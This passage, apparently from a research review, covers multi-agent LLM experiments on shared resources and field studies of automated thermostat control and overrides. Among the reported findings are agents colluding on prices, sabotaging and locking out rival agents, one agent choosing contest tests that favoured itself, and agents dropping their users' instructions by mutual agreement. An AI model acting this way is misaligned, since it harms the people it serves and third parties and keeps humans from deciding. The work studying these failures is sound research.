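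Scarcity changes the result more clearly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together they were 11 kWh short each night. Each household's agent could store the surplus, contribute it to the reserve, switch off some demand or draw on the reserve, but the agents couldn't communicate. Each agent was instructed to keep its own household supplied throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

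The reserve refilled each day by

*r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)*,

where *S* is the energy in it, *K* its capacity and *r* the rate of renewal. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full. With a capacity of 60 kWh and a rate of 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh regains 9.17 kWh, but a reserve of 10 kWh regains only about 5.1. Overuse therefore makes the next shortage worse.

The researchers varied the rate and ran each condition ten times with four copies of each model. They measured how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds.

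| Most the reserve can regain in a day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty. The initial gap between demand and renewal was only 1.83 kWh. Leaving aside losses and wear, the households could have closed it by each using about 0.46 kWh less per night, under 5% of their needs. Instead, they bought expensive grid power, nearly all of it in the second half of the run.

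Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would have drained it in much the same way as the language models did. The agents therefore behaved as if they were impatient, although the experiment can't distinguish impatience from poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refilled. Longer reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but didn't help the other two models.

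The ban on communication may also have mattered. Ostrom reported in her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that people in laboratory experiments overharvest when they are isolated and anonymous, and overharvest less when they are allowed to talk. Agents from different companies in the same building might also have no common channel for communication.

Restraint is even harder when there are many agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, consider assistants that serve different users and share one online service. The assistants act too quickly and too often for users to approve each decision, so users give only general directions. The researchers had three language models write strategies for selfish and public-spirited assistants, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was doing better. In larger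 groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did worse.

The rules of one of their games suggest why. A restrained agent takes half of an equal share of the stock, while a greedy one takes the whole share. Starting from a full stock, one greedy agent doubles its take in a group of either four or 64, but it leaves the next round's stock about 16% smaller in the group of four and less than 1% smaller in the group of 64. A user who copies a successful neighbour's settings would hardly notice the damage until many others had done the same.

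### An agent that moves last

All the agents in those games had equal powers. A building's operator usually has more power than its tenants, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests the effect of such an imbalance. It adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. Each agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes. Each remaining dollar is worth one point, split equally among the four.

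If every agent takes $15, each earns 5 points from its own dollars and 15 from the $60 left over, and the pool refills. An agent that takes another $3 earns one more point from its own dollars but 0.75 fewer from the remainder, a net gain of 0.25 points. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75 points.

Borah compared this game with three unequal versions:

- A boss chooses after seeing what the others took, but may take no more than the $30 that anyone may take.
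- A king also chooses last and may take everything that is left.
- A second kind of king announces the size of the pool to the others beforehand, and may lie about it.

He gave detailed results for six models, with five runs of each model in each version.

| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 of 30 | 912 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 625 |
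| King | 7 of 30 | 308 |
| King who may lie | 4 of 30 | 260 |

On average, each model's survival rate fell by 53.3% with a boss, 76.7% with a king and 86.7% with a king who could lie. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more.

The king usually harmed itself too. If the others take $15 each and leave $75, the king can take $15, earn 20 points and let the pool refill. If it takes all $75 instead, it earns 25 points once and gives up 20 points in every later round. A king that planned ahead would wait until the final round, as the kings based on GPT-4o and o3 did in the runs where their pools survived.

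The boss's results show that a limit on each agent can be useless. Four agents that each take the permitted $30 empty the pool in one round. To protect it, the limits would have to add up to no more than $60, the amount that can grow back.

The operator's agent in the building has several of the king's advantages. It sees the other agents' requests, controls the chillers and may be the only one that knows how much cooling is available. If the tenants' agents could read a meter, they would know this too. However, the simulated kings did not face contracts, regulators or tenants who could move out. The figures for individual models are also rough because each model had only five runs.

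### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom's third principle is that users should have a say in the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents that power in a version of GovSim. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. They discuss laws and write them as short programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the simulated world and shows the voters its predicted effects. A majority can enact the law, which then stays in force in later rounds.

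Rehm ran eight models five times each under three levels of supply. In the two harsher conditions, the lake's capacity declined during the game.

| Condition | Catch the lake can finally sustain | Catch five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

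When the resource was abundant, self-government raised survival by 22.5 percentage points. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, but that figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The benefit is therefore plausible but not firmly established. Under fatal scarcity, laws made no significant difference.

"Survival" here means that the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group deliberately expelled members. Under fatal scarcity, the lake could eventually feed four agents, so the group could survive by expelling one early enough. The agents often proposed laws to expel members and then voted them down. Across all three conditions, a law whose preview named the agent it would expel passed only 1.6% of the time. Of the 118 such laws under fatal scarcity, 91 would have expelled at least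 two agents, which was more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed.

Rehm then tested three changes to the fatal condition. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Giving the agents more time to reason raised it to 27.5%, but all the successful groups had expelled at least one member. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the treasury. In the building, stored cooling could serve the same purpose, getting everyone through the afternoon without a vote on whom to cut off.

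The wording of the ballot had a large effect on approval. Rehm took one real law and changed only the time at which it would expel an agent. When the preview included the name of an agent that would be expelled at once, voters approved the law 8.3% of the time. When the expulsion would happen in some future crisis and the preview included no name, they approved it 54.7% of the time. Most voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it. Adding a sentence that named the future victim brought approval down to 32.6%.

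A single sentence in the prompt could also determine whether an agent gave up its place. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. A landlord who configured the tenants' agents could write a note about duty. The agents were more reluctant to break a procedure than to cause harm. Telling them that removal required evidence and a prior warning reduced support for expelling a peer by 28 points, while telling them that the peer would not survive reduced it by 10.

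These results come from small groups in one simulated fishery, and other voting rules might change them. They still suggest a danger in letting agents vote on rules about people's basic needs. The agents might reject a rule that cuts off the flats today but accept one that cuts off the "lowest-priority user" when capacity falls below 60 kW, even if the flats will certainly be that user. A hard limit would prevent the agents from voting on either rule.

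### A written ban and an enforced one

An operator could try to prevent such behaviour by prohibiting it in every agent's instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with an enforced one in a simulated market, where two companies' agents repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The companies could compete in both products, or they could reduce competition by each quietly specialising in a different one.

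The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. In the first, the agents had no rule against dividing the market. In the second, their prompts forbade it. In the third, separate software looked for signs of collusion in the public results and moved offending companies from a warning to a fine to suspension. Companies could return to good standing, and a permanent log recorded each step. This third arrangement resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, and it punishes collusion after the fact rather than blocking it in advance.

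Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without a rule and 5.6% of those with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

According to the researchers, sanctions deter collusion when *pS* is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, where *p* is the chance that monitoring leads to a sanction and *S* is the expected loss from that sanction. The condition doesn't require an agent to care about the rule.

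The enforced arrangement also gave the agents a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the written ban was a fixed text. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the repeated, specific reminders rather than the fines. The monitoring software also checked for the same kind of market division that the researchers used to score the results, so the agents might have colluded in other ways that the score missed. The experiment involved a market rather than a commons, so a building's operators would have to test whether the same sanctions stop its agents from taking too much cooling.

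### Copies that make the same choice

Most of the commons experiments gave every agent in a group the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how this can cause problems. In one test, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

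Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs in a shared queue for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send more requests when the others did, but the extra requests left less capacity for useful work. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on procedures, though it says success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

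Coordination can also benefit the agents' principals while harming other people. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A forum that helps the agents in a building share cooling could also help the operator's agent and the shop's agent agree on terms that hurt the flats' residents.

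Agents can avoid conflict without cooperating. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, two older models made many changes to the shared code that clashed and never reached the final version. Two newer models avoided most clashes by hardly touching each other's files. Only the most recent model tested, Sonnet 5, both worked on shared files and completed most of its changes. Agents managing a building can't always avoid clashes by working separately, because they share the chillers' output.

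The agents also had trouble judging what others told them. In one test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When the lying increased, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In another test, each agent in a group of four had information the others lacked, and the group could find the right answer only if its members took each other's information seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. If only the flats' agent knows that a resident is ill, the others may carry on with the plan they already favour.

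Real buildings would probably mix agents from several companies, which might make simultaneous mistakes rarer and misunderstandings more common. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet built a true society of agents, which they say requires individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population that interacts over time. They ran no experiment, but warn that well-resourced users' agents could monopolise scarce appointment slots, and suggest caps or priority queues. Agents could monopolise places in a gym class in the same way.

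### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's most direct test of conflict was based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to one computer system and told each to rewrite the system's software in a different programming language, so only one could succeed. Each copy started without any information that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model.

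The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Every model tested resorted to sabotage, which included disabling the others' access, shutting down their work and disguising its own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
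- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens of conflicts were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. An agent in a building that did the same could leave the flats without cooling until it changed course, and the ending would still count as peaceful. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

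In some truces, the agents did what a sensible user might want. They worked out that they had conflicting orders, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, they settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

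An agreement between agents therefore doesn't show that the people they serve have consented. Each user had asked for a particular language, and nothing in those instructions authorised an agent to let a contest decide whether the request was met, let alone a contest whose tests a rival had helped to choose. The same could happen if the building's agents agreed to give the cooling to whoever produced the most income per kilowatt. The shop would get the cooling, and the log would record that every agent had agreed, because the flats' agent would have conceded under that rule.

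No real users had a stake in these episodes, and nobody depended on the simulated fish or electricity, so the experiments can't show whether people would have welcomed a quick compromise or objected to it. A principal could settle part of this in advance by stating which requests the agent may give up and which it must bring back for a decision. On a hot afternoon, the building would also need a safe way to divide the cooling while the agents waited for an answer.

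## Field studies of people living with automated control

Many designs let people override the software, but this protects a resident only if she notices the problem, can reach the controls, knows how to use them and thinks it is worth the trouble. Electricity companies and thermostat makers already adjust customers' thermostats, so thousands of homes now provide evidence on how often people override automated settings.

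### Turning down other people's air conditioning

Supply and demand on an electricity grid must always match, and meeting peak demand on a hot afternoon is expensive. Demand response programmes get customers to use less electricity at such times. The utility can ask customers to cut back, or it can change their thermostats or switch off their equipment itself, which is called direct load control. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that customers in either kind of programme can override the change but lose their payment if they do.

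Researchers mostly treat overrides as a problem to reduce. Utilities commit to a certain cut in demand, and *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) reports $3.7 million in penalties in 2017 for programmes that fell short. Data on overrides can also show how often people use the protection that an override offers. The software in these homes is much simpler than the negotiating agents in the experiments, and usually only one system controls the thermostat. The studies therefore provide evidence about conflicts between a person and a system, but little about conflicts between agents.

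A utility typically changes every participant's thermostat setting by the same amount. Kane and Sharma point out that people who are trying to save energy may already keep their homes at the edge of what they find comfortable, so the change affects them most. A household that wants 74°F (23°C) and expects the utility to add 4 degrees could compensate by setting its thermostat to 70°F beforehand, much as the shop's agent could exaggerate its demand for cooling.

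### An experiment with 2,133 thermostats

Some of the best evidence on who bears the discomfort comes from Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues worked with the thermostat company ecobee to test a feature that responds to these prices automatically (*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, 2025). It cools the home before the price rises, then lets the temperature drift up during the most expensive hours, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Customers choose a strength from 1 (off) to 5, and the default is 4.

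In August 2019, ecobee encouraged a random group of customers to enrol in the software that contains the feature. The analysis covers 1,319 encouraged households and 814 that weren't encouraged. About 80% of the encouraged households enrolled, but only 367 activated the feature, because activation also required details about their electricity supplier and prices. The customers had agreed to share their data with researchers but didn't know they were in an experiment.

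People who choose to automate their homes may differ from people who don't, so comparing the 367 with everyone else would be misleading. Blonz and colleagues instead compared all the encouraged households with all the others, then scaled up the difference. During peak hours, air conditioners in the encouraged group ran for 1.73 minutes less per hour. Encouragement raised use of the feature by about 24 percentage points, so the effect in a home that used it was roughly

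*1.73 ÷ 0.24 = 7.2 minutes per hour*.

The full calculation gives 7.28 minutes, a reduction of 88%. It assumes that encouragement had an effect only through this feature. That may not be quite true, since 701 encouraged households enrolled without activating it and could still have used the software's other energy-saving functions.

The feature raised the thermostat setting by an average of 1.68°F (0.9°C) during peak hours. The researchers estimated discomfort as the difference between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour and weekday in July, before the experiment. They counted only hours when a sensor detected motion in the home. If a household usually chose 72°F, an hour at 74°F with someone home counted as 2 degrees of discomfort.

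On this measure, average discomfort rose by only about 0.2°F (0.1°C). But the average counts empty homes as having zero discomfort, and households differed widely. In the third of homes with the most daytime movement, discomfort rose by 0.4 to 1.0°F. The other two-thirds had no significant increase even though their air conditioners also ran less, which Blonz and colleagues call a "win-win". The people who were usually at home bore all the measured discomfort, in return for household savings that averaged 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

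The study doesn't report who those people were, but someone at home on a weekday afternoon may well be retired, ill or looking after a small child. The measure could also miss some of them. Kane and Sharma cite research in which motion sensors detected people only 33% of the time they were present. An ill person lying still in a room without a sensor could spend the afternoon in the heat without adding to the household's discomfort score.

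Blonz and colleagues recorded an override when someone manually lowered the temperature setting during peak hours. People did this on about 5% of summer days. The rate was 2.8% on days when the outdoor temperature stayed below about 70°F (21°C), and above 6% when it exceeded 80°F (27°C). After an override, temperature settings were no higher than in homes without the feature.

The 5% figure is not the share of days on which people rejected the automation. It includes households that never had the feature and people who were only changing their own schedule. It also leaves out days when the customer had already fixed the temperature by 10 a.m. with a "hold", which stops the feature from changing it, so a customer who did this every morning would never appear in the count. Before the experiment, holds were in effect for about 20 minutes of the average daytime hour.

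Overrides also come late, when people are already uncomfortable. After the feature raised the setting at 11 a.m., the average home took about three hours to become uncomfortably warm. In a separate analysis of overrides from the previous summer, discomfort rose quickly just before people acted and fell slowly afterwards. That delay is tolerable for someone who is slightly too warm, but it matters more for people the heat could make ill, who would be safer if the temperature had never risen that far.

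### When doing nothing counts as agreeing

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters which choice requires effort, a question the Ontario experiment leaves open. The study ran for 17 months with a large Canadian utility. The researchers randomly assigned each eligible household to one of three programmes, which it could accept or decline. Each household received its own random schedule of three or four three-hour "peak events" a month, and could earn money by using less electricity during them.

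| Programme | What happened during an event | Households | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility turned down heating, water heaters or car chargers unless the household stopped it | 177 | −26.3% |
| Tech | The household could turn down the same kinds of equipment from a phone | 184 | −4.8% |
| Manual | The household had to make any changes by hand | 242 | −5.3% |

Households in the Central and Tech programmes had the same equipment and a similar app. The programmes differed mainly in what happened when a household did nothing, and this difference made the reduction about five times as large. People in the Central programme opted out in only 4% of the cases in which the utility was controlling a device.

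A utility could not fairly cite that 4% as proof that its customers approve. The Tech households also did very little, and by the same reasoning their inaction would prove that customers prefer to keep their heating on. Most people may have been willing to accept either result and unwilling to spend time changing it. Participants had little reason to pay attention, since a household that cut its use by 26% in a normal event earned one Canadian dollar.

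Some results suggest that people paid attention when the change affected them. About 90% of the opt-outs involved thermostats, and few involved water heaters or car chargers. A household can feel a colder room within an hour, but it may never notice that the water heater was off. The app's records are also evidence against the idea that Central households wanted to opt out but forgot. On event days when they opened the app, their electricity use fell by about 25%, compared with 22% on days when they didn't. If many had wanted to opt out, the reduction should have been smaller on days when they had the button in front of them. This is only a correlation, though, because people chose when to open the app.

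About 70% of participants answered a survey at the end of the trial. Households earning over C$150,000 a year had reduced their use by about ten percentage points less than those earning under C$50,000, after adjusting for programme and appliances. Bailey and colleagues think the reason may be that richer people value their time more. Another possibility is that a dollar matters more to poorer people, who would then give up more comfort for the same payment. There is some evidence against this, since doubling the top reward to C$6 did not produce a significantly larger reduction.

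In the trial, the Central group's use of the shared electricity supply jumped after each event, when control returned to normal and heaters and chargers came back on together. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the utility could stagger the restart, but someone would then have to decide whose home warms up first.

### What the thermostat logs add

Researchers have also analysed overrides in existing programmes. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) used records from the summer of 2019 for 6,389 connected thermostats in North America. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things.

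| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian utility trial, 2022–23 | Devices taken out of the utility's control during an event | 4% |
| Ontario homes, summer | Days with a peak-hour override, with or without the automated feature | About 5% |
| North American thermostats, summer 2019 | Overrides during demand response events | 12.9% |
| Massachusetts pilot, 3-hour event | Participants who overrode or opted out | 10% |
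| Massachusetts pilot, 8-hour event | Participants who overrode or opted out | Up to 30% |
| Another study of ecobee users | Overrides of direct load control | 35% |

Kane and Sharma report the Massachusetts figures, and the 35% comes from *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*. It would be wrong to rank the programmes by these numbers. The two Massachusetts figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same pilot, and they suggest that people tolerate three-hour events much more readily than eight-hour ones. The 2021 study also found that override rates depended on event length, as well as the outdoor temperature, how often people normally adjusted their thermostats and their experience of previous events.

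Counting overrides only during an event can miss other reactions. *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* therefore also examined thermostat use around each event. Someone who turns the air conditioning to maximum as soon as the utility restores control may have disliked the event as much as someone who overrode it.

Kane and Sharma measured how quickly people adjust their thermostats by hand. They had data from about 27,000 thermostats and concentrated on some 1,400 homes with one occupant. They looked at manual changes made within two hours of the previous change in setting, while sensors suggested that the person was at home. Half of the 2°F (1.1°C) changes came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F (4.4°C) changes within about 15 minutes. A later dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand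 response applications*, describes these as response times to changes of 2 and 8 degrees.

The original figures don't show that most people will correct a large automated change within a quarter of an hour, though that description could suggest it. The 2 and 8 degrees are the sizes of people's own corrections, not of the changes they were correcting, and the medians include only people who acted. If a utility raised the temperature in 100 homes, and ten people responded after about 15 minutes while 90 never did, the median would still be about 15 minutes. Also, more than half of the manual changes followed an earlier manual change by the same user, and the data contained too few demand response events to analyse separately.

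The dissertation then proposes that discomfort builds up over time until a person acts. It uses data from 634 thermostats to compare this theory with two others, in which people act once the temperature leaves their comfort zone or after a fixed delay. The new theory predicted the timing of overrides better on one statistical measure and about equally well on another. If it is right, a small temperature change could cause no overrides in one hour and many in four. A low override rate in a short event might then mean only that the event ended before enough discomfort had built up for people to act.

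Utilities could use this knowledge to tailor events, as the 2021 study recommends, so that they succeed more often and disturb people less. The same data could also help a utility find people who seldom object. In a study of about 5,000 US households, *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) found that a customer's past overrides helped predict their response to later events. A system that learned only to avoid overrides might therefore make its largest temperature changes in the households least likely to override them. Its override rate would fall even if those households included people who couldn't work the thermostat.

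### Four explanations for a low override rate

People may leave an automated change in place because they agree with it, don't notice it, feel little discomfort from it or don't know how to stop it. The data give some support to each explanation.

The evidence for little discomfort is the strongest. The average temperature difference in Ontario was small, and people overrode more often in hot weather. The Massachusetts pilot also supports this explanation, since more people dropped out of the longer event. These results suggest that people act when the discomfort gets bad enough, which is reassuring for healthy adults who can reach a thermostat. They are weaker evidence about people who don't realise how hot they are getting.

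Inattention also matters. The Canadian trial showed how much depends on the default, and in Ontario 72% of enrolled households still had their initial strength setting at the last check, about six months after launch. Of the 318 households that did change it, 45% chose greater savings and less comfort. Leaving the setting alone didn't always mean forgetting about it, because another 100 households had effectively refused the feature during enrolment by choosing the lowest setting.

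Ignorance of the controls is less convincing as a general explanation, because someone overrode the thermostat at least once in 1,649 of the 2,133 Ontario households. Some people may still misunderstand what the thermostat does. Kane and Sharma describe a common mistaken belief that a bigger change in the setting will heat or cool the room faster. In their data, about 20% of users made several changes in a row, which fits this belief. Some of the quick 8-degree corrections might also come from this misunderstanding rather than from greater discomfort.

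Agreement is the hardest explanation to test. Participants joined voluntarily and received notice of each event, which are better signs of consent than a lack of objection during an event. The Central programme gave the utility control, yet its acceptance rate of 42% wasn't much lower than the Tech programme's 48%, so giving up control didn't put many people off. But joining a programme in spring doesn't mean agreeing to automated control on every hot afternoon that follows, and poorer households may be reluctant to withdraw if they would lose a payment.

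People sometimes act for reasons other than temperature. Pathak and colleagues sent short surveys to the phones of every adult in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado, both after thermostat changes and at random times. Participants explained their actions in 220 of the 528 responses. Of these explanations, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold, 19 mentioned another person, and one mentioned money. One participant's whole explanation was "Wife", and another wrote that others in the household would complain.

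The study was small and used volunteers, and their explanations covered actions such as opening windows and changing clothes as well as using the thermostat. Unusually, and to its credit, it included answers from all the adults in each home. These answers suggest that a thermostat change may result from an argument, or from one person's guess about what another will tolerate, though a log would show only the new temperature.

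### People missing from the data

A thermostat log has one setting for the whole household, so it can't show whether everyone in the home agreed. Kane and Sharma found almost the same response times in single-occupant homes as in their full dataset, and concluded that social factors had little effect on how people used their thermostats. But they could study only the changes that somebody made. If one person in each household controlled the thermostat and ignored everyone else, the timing might look the same. A teenager without the app, or a father visiting for the week, would not appear in the data unless they persuaded someone else to change the setting.

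The households also differ from the wider population. Most of the thermostat research uses data from ecobee customers who chose to share it. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses the same source to study a voluntary request to save energy, and warns that these customers may respond differently from other people. Blonz and colleagues note that the US part of the data has more detached and other single-family homes, and fewer people living alone, than a national survey. Bailey and colleagues restricted their trial to homeowners and excluded apartments.

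The evidence that might best justify using automated control in tenants' homes therefore includes few tenants. A 4% opt-out rate among homeowners doesn't show how often tenants would opt out, or whether they could if the landlord had chosen the thermostat and held the account.

### Software that asks before it acts

A system can also ask people before changing their settings, rather than change them and let people object. *SAVES* (Kwak, Varakantham and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed for a university building in Los Angeles, in which agents negotiate with the occupants to save energy. Each office and meeting room has an agent that tries to reduce the room's energy use, while an agent on an occupant's handheld device represents that person's preferences. If two people have booked a large meeting room, for instance, the room's agent can suggest that they move to a small, sunny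 office that needs less lighting.

The agent has to choose between saving energy and protecting each person's comfort. It does so by limiting regret, which is the difference between the best possible result for one goal and the result that the chosen plan delivers. The agent looks for the plan whose largest regret is as small as possible. Kwak and colleagues compared this method with one that simply added up all the goals with equal weights, and gave these results for a simulated meeting with two people:

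| Goal | Regret when adding the goals | Regret under SAVES |
|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | 443.5 | 162.8 |
| First person's comfort | 15.3 | 162.8 |
| Second person's comfort | 15.3 | 97.6 |

The SAVES result lowers the largest regret from 443.5 to 162.8, which is why they call it well balanced, but it also leaves both people much further from the comfort they wanted. The method treats energy saving as a third party with an equal claim to a good result. That may be reasonable in a building that wastes a lot of power, but it is a choice about how much comfort people should give up, and calling the calculation fair doesn't justify that choice. A designer who wanted fairness between people could compare only their regrets and treat the energy target as a separate limit.

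In simulations of two floors, SAVES used 31% less energy than the building's existing controls, with similar average satisfaction. About 40% of the saving came from group tasks such as moving meetings. The researchers checked their energy model against real meter readings and based the simulated occupants on the temperature preferences of 242 people who used the building. However, the simulation assumed that occupants accepted suggestions at a fixed rate, so it did not test how real people would respond.

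That rate came from a much simpler trial with 22 staff members who had their own offices in seven university buildings. Twice a day for three days, the system emailed them a suggestion to reduce their lighting, and sensors recorded whether they did. Half of them also received information about energy use and the environmental benefit, such as how much carbon dioxide the building could save in a year.

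Participants followed 19 of 66 plain requests (28.8%) and 45 of 66 requests that gave reasons (68.2%). Each group had 11 people, who received six messages each. The difference is statistically significant, but the trial lasted three days, which is too short to show whether people would keep responding. None of the participants shared a room, so the trial didn't test the group negotiations that produced much of the simulated saving. People who agree to dim their own lights might not agree to let strangers hold meetings in their offices.

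The trial used a different default from direct load control. If a member of staff ignored the email, the lights stayed as they were, whereas someone who ignores a direct load control message loses some heating or cooling. Asking first protects people who are busy, asleep or unaware of the request, but the Canadian results suggest it may save much less energy when requests arrive several times a month for over a year. A building could combine the two approaches by making changes automatically where occupants hardly notice, such as the timing of a water heater, and asking before it warms an occupied room.

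### Who holds the controls

One member of a household often decides what the software may do. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Geeng and Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes through interviews and brief surveys answered during daily life. Most of the participants had led the decision to get the devices. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in selecting, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children also negotiated over how the devices were used.

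Participants reported few privacy worries among the people they lived with, but Geeng and Roesner acknowledge that this may reflect who they recruited. People who install a system are less likely to feel shut out by it. The study is therefore good evidence that installers have extra power, but it only weakly supports the idea that the people they live with are content with this.

In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tried to share control of smart homes more evenly among residents. Their app could restrict control based on a user's location, let some people supervise others' access, and notify the household when someone changed a device. Seven households tested it for a month. Notifications could help a resident find out who had turned up the thermostat, and location limits could prevent a person at work from changing the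 temperature for those at home. However, the researchers chose households that generally got along, so the trial can't show how well these features would work if the person in charge of the app used it to control a partner.

The Ontario feature shows how the installer's choices affect everyone else in the home. Whoever enrolled the home accepted the terms and chose how strongly the software could act, while another adult might only be able to lower the temperature at the wall for an afternoon. The company behind the system may be able to disable the override even for the account holder, as customers in Colorado found in 2022.

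Whoever pays the energy bill can also gain control of the temperature. In the university building that Kwak and colleagues studied, facility managers set the temperature, and the occupants had no direct financial interest in saving energy. The managers aimed for 70 to 75°F (21 to 24°C) during normal hours and allowed 50 to 90°F (10 to 32°C) at other times. In the simulation, this schedule sharply reduced the satisfaction of people who stayed after 6 p.m. The managers in the Dutch office trial kept similar control.

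Some shared offices set the temperature by vote instead of allowing individual overrides. Kane and Sharma mention Comfy, a commercial system that uses occupants' votes instead of a standard estimate of comfort. Voting gives people a say without requiring access to the thermostat, but a worker who needs a cooler room for medical reasons may still need someone with the authority to make an exception.

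## Case reports of people overruled or displaced

In most thermostat programmes, people who dislike an automated setting can cancel it. Much of the evidence about people who couldn't cancel an automated decision comes from reports of single incidents. Four of these reports concern electricity in Colorado, places in a gym class in Melbourne, school buses in Boston and pavements in Chicago. The reports show how a protection can fail but not how often it does. Only some of the incidents involve more than one agent. Two companies' robots share Chicago's pavements, but a single assistant caused the trouble in Melbourne. The Boston software wasn't an agent, because it only proposed a plan, which couldn't take effect unless officials adopted it.

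### A locked thermostat in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo left the utility Xcel Energy short of power while temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C) and air conditioner use was heavy. Xcel cut demand through AC Rewards, its direct load control programme. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours.

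All of them had joined voluntarily for a $100 credit plus $25 a year, and they could normally override a change. That afternoon, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Dozens of customers complained on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). If those readings were right, some homes were 3°C above the temperature ceiling in Ghoroghi's building.

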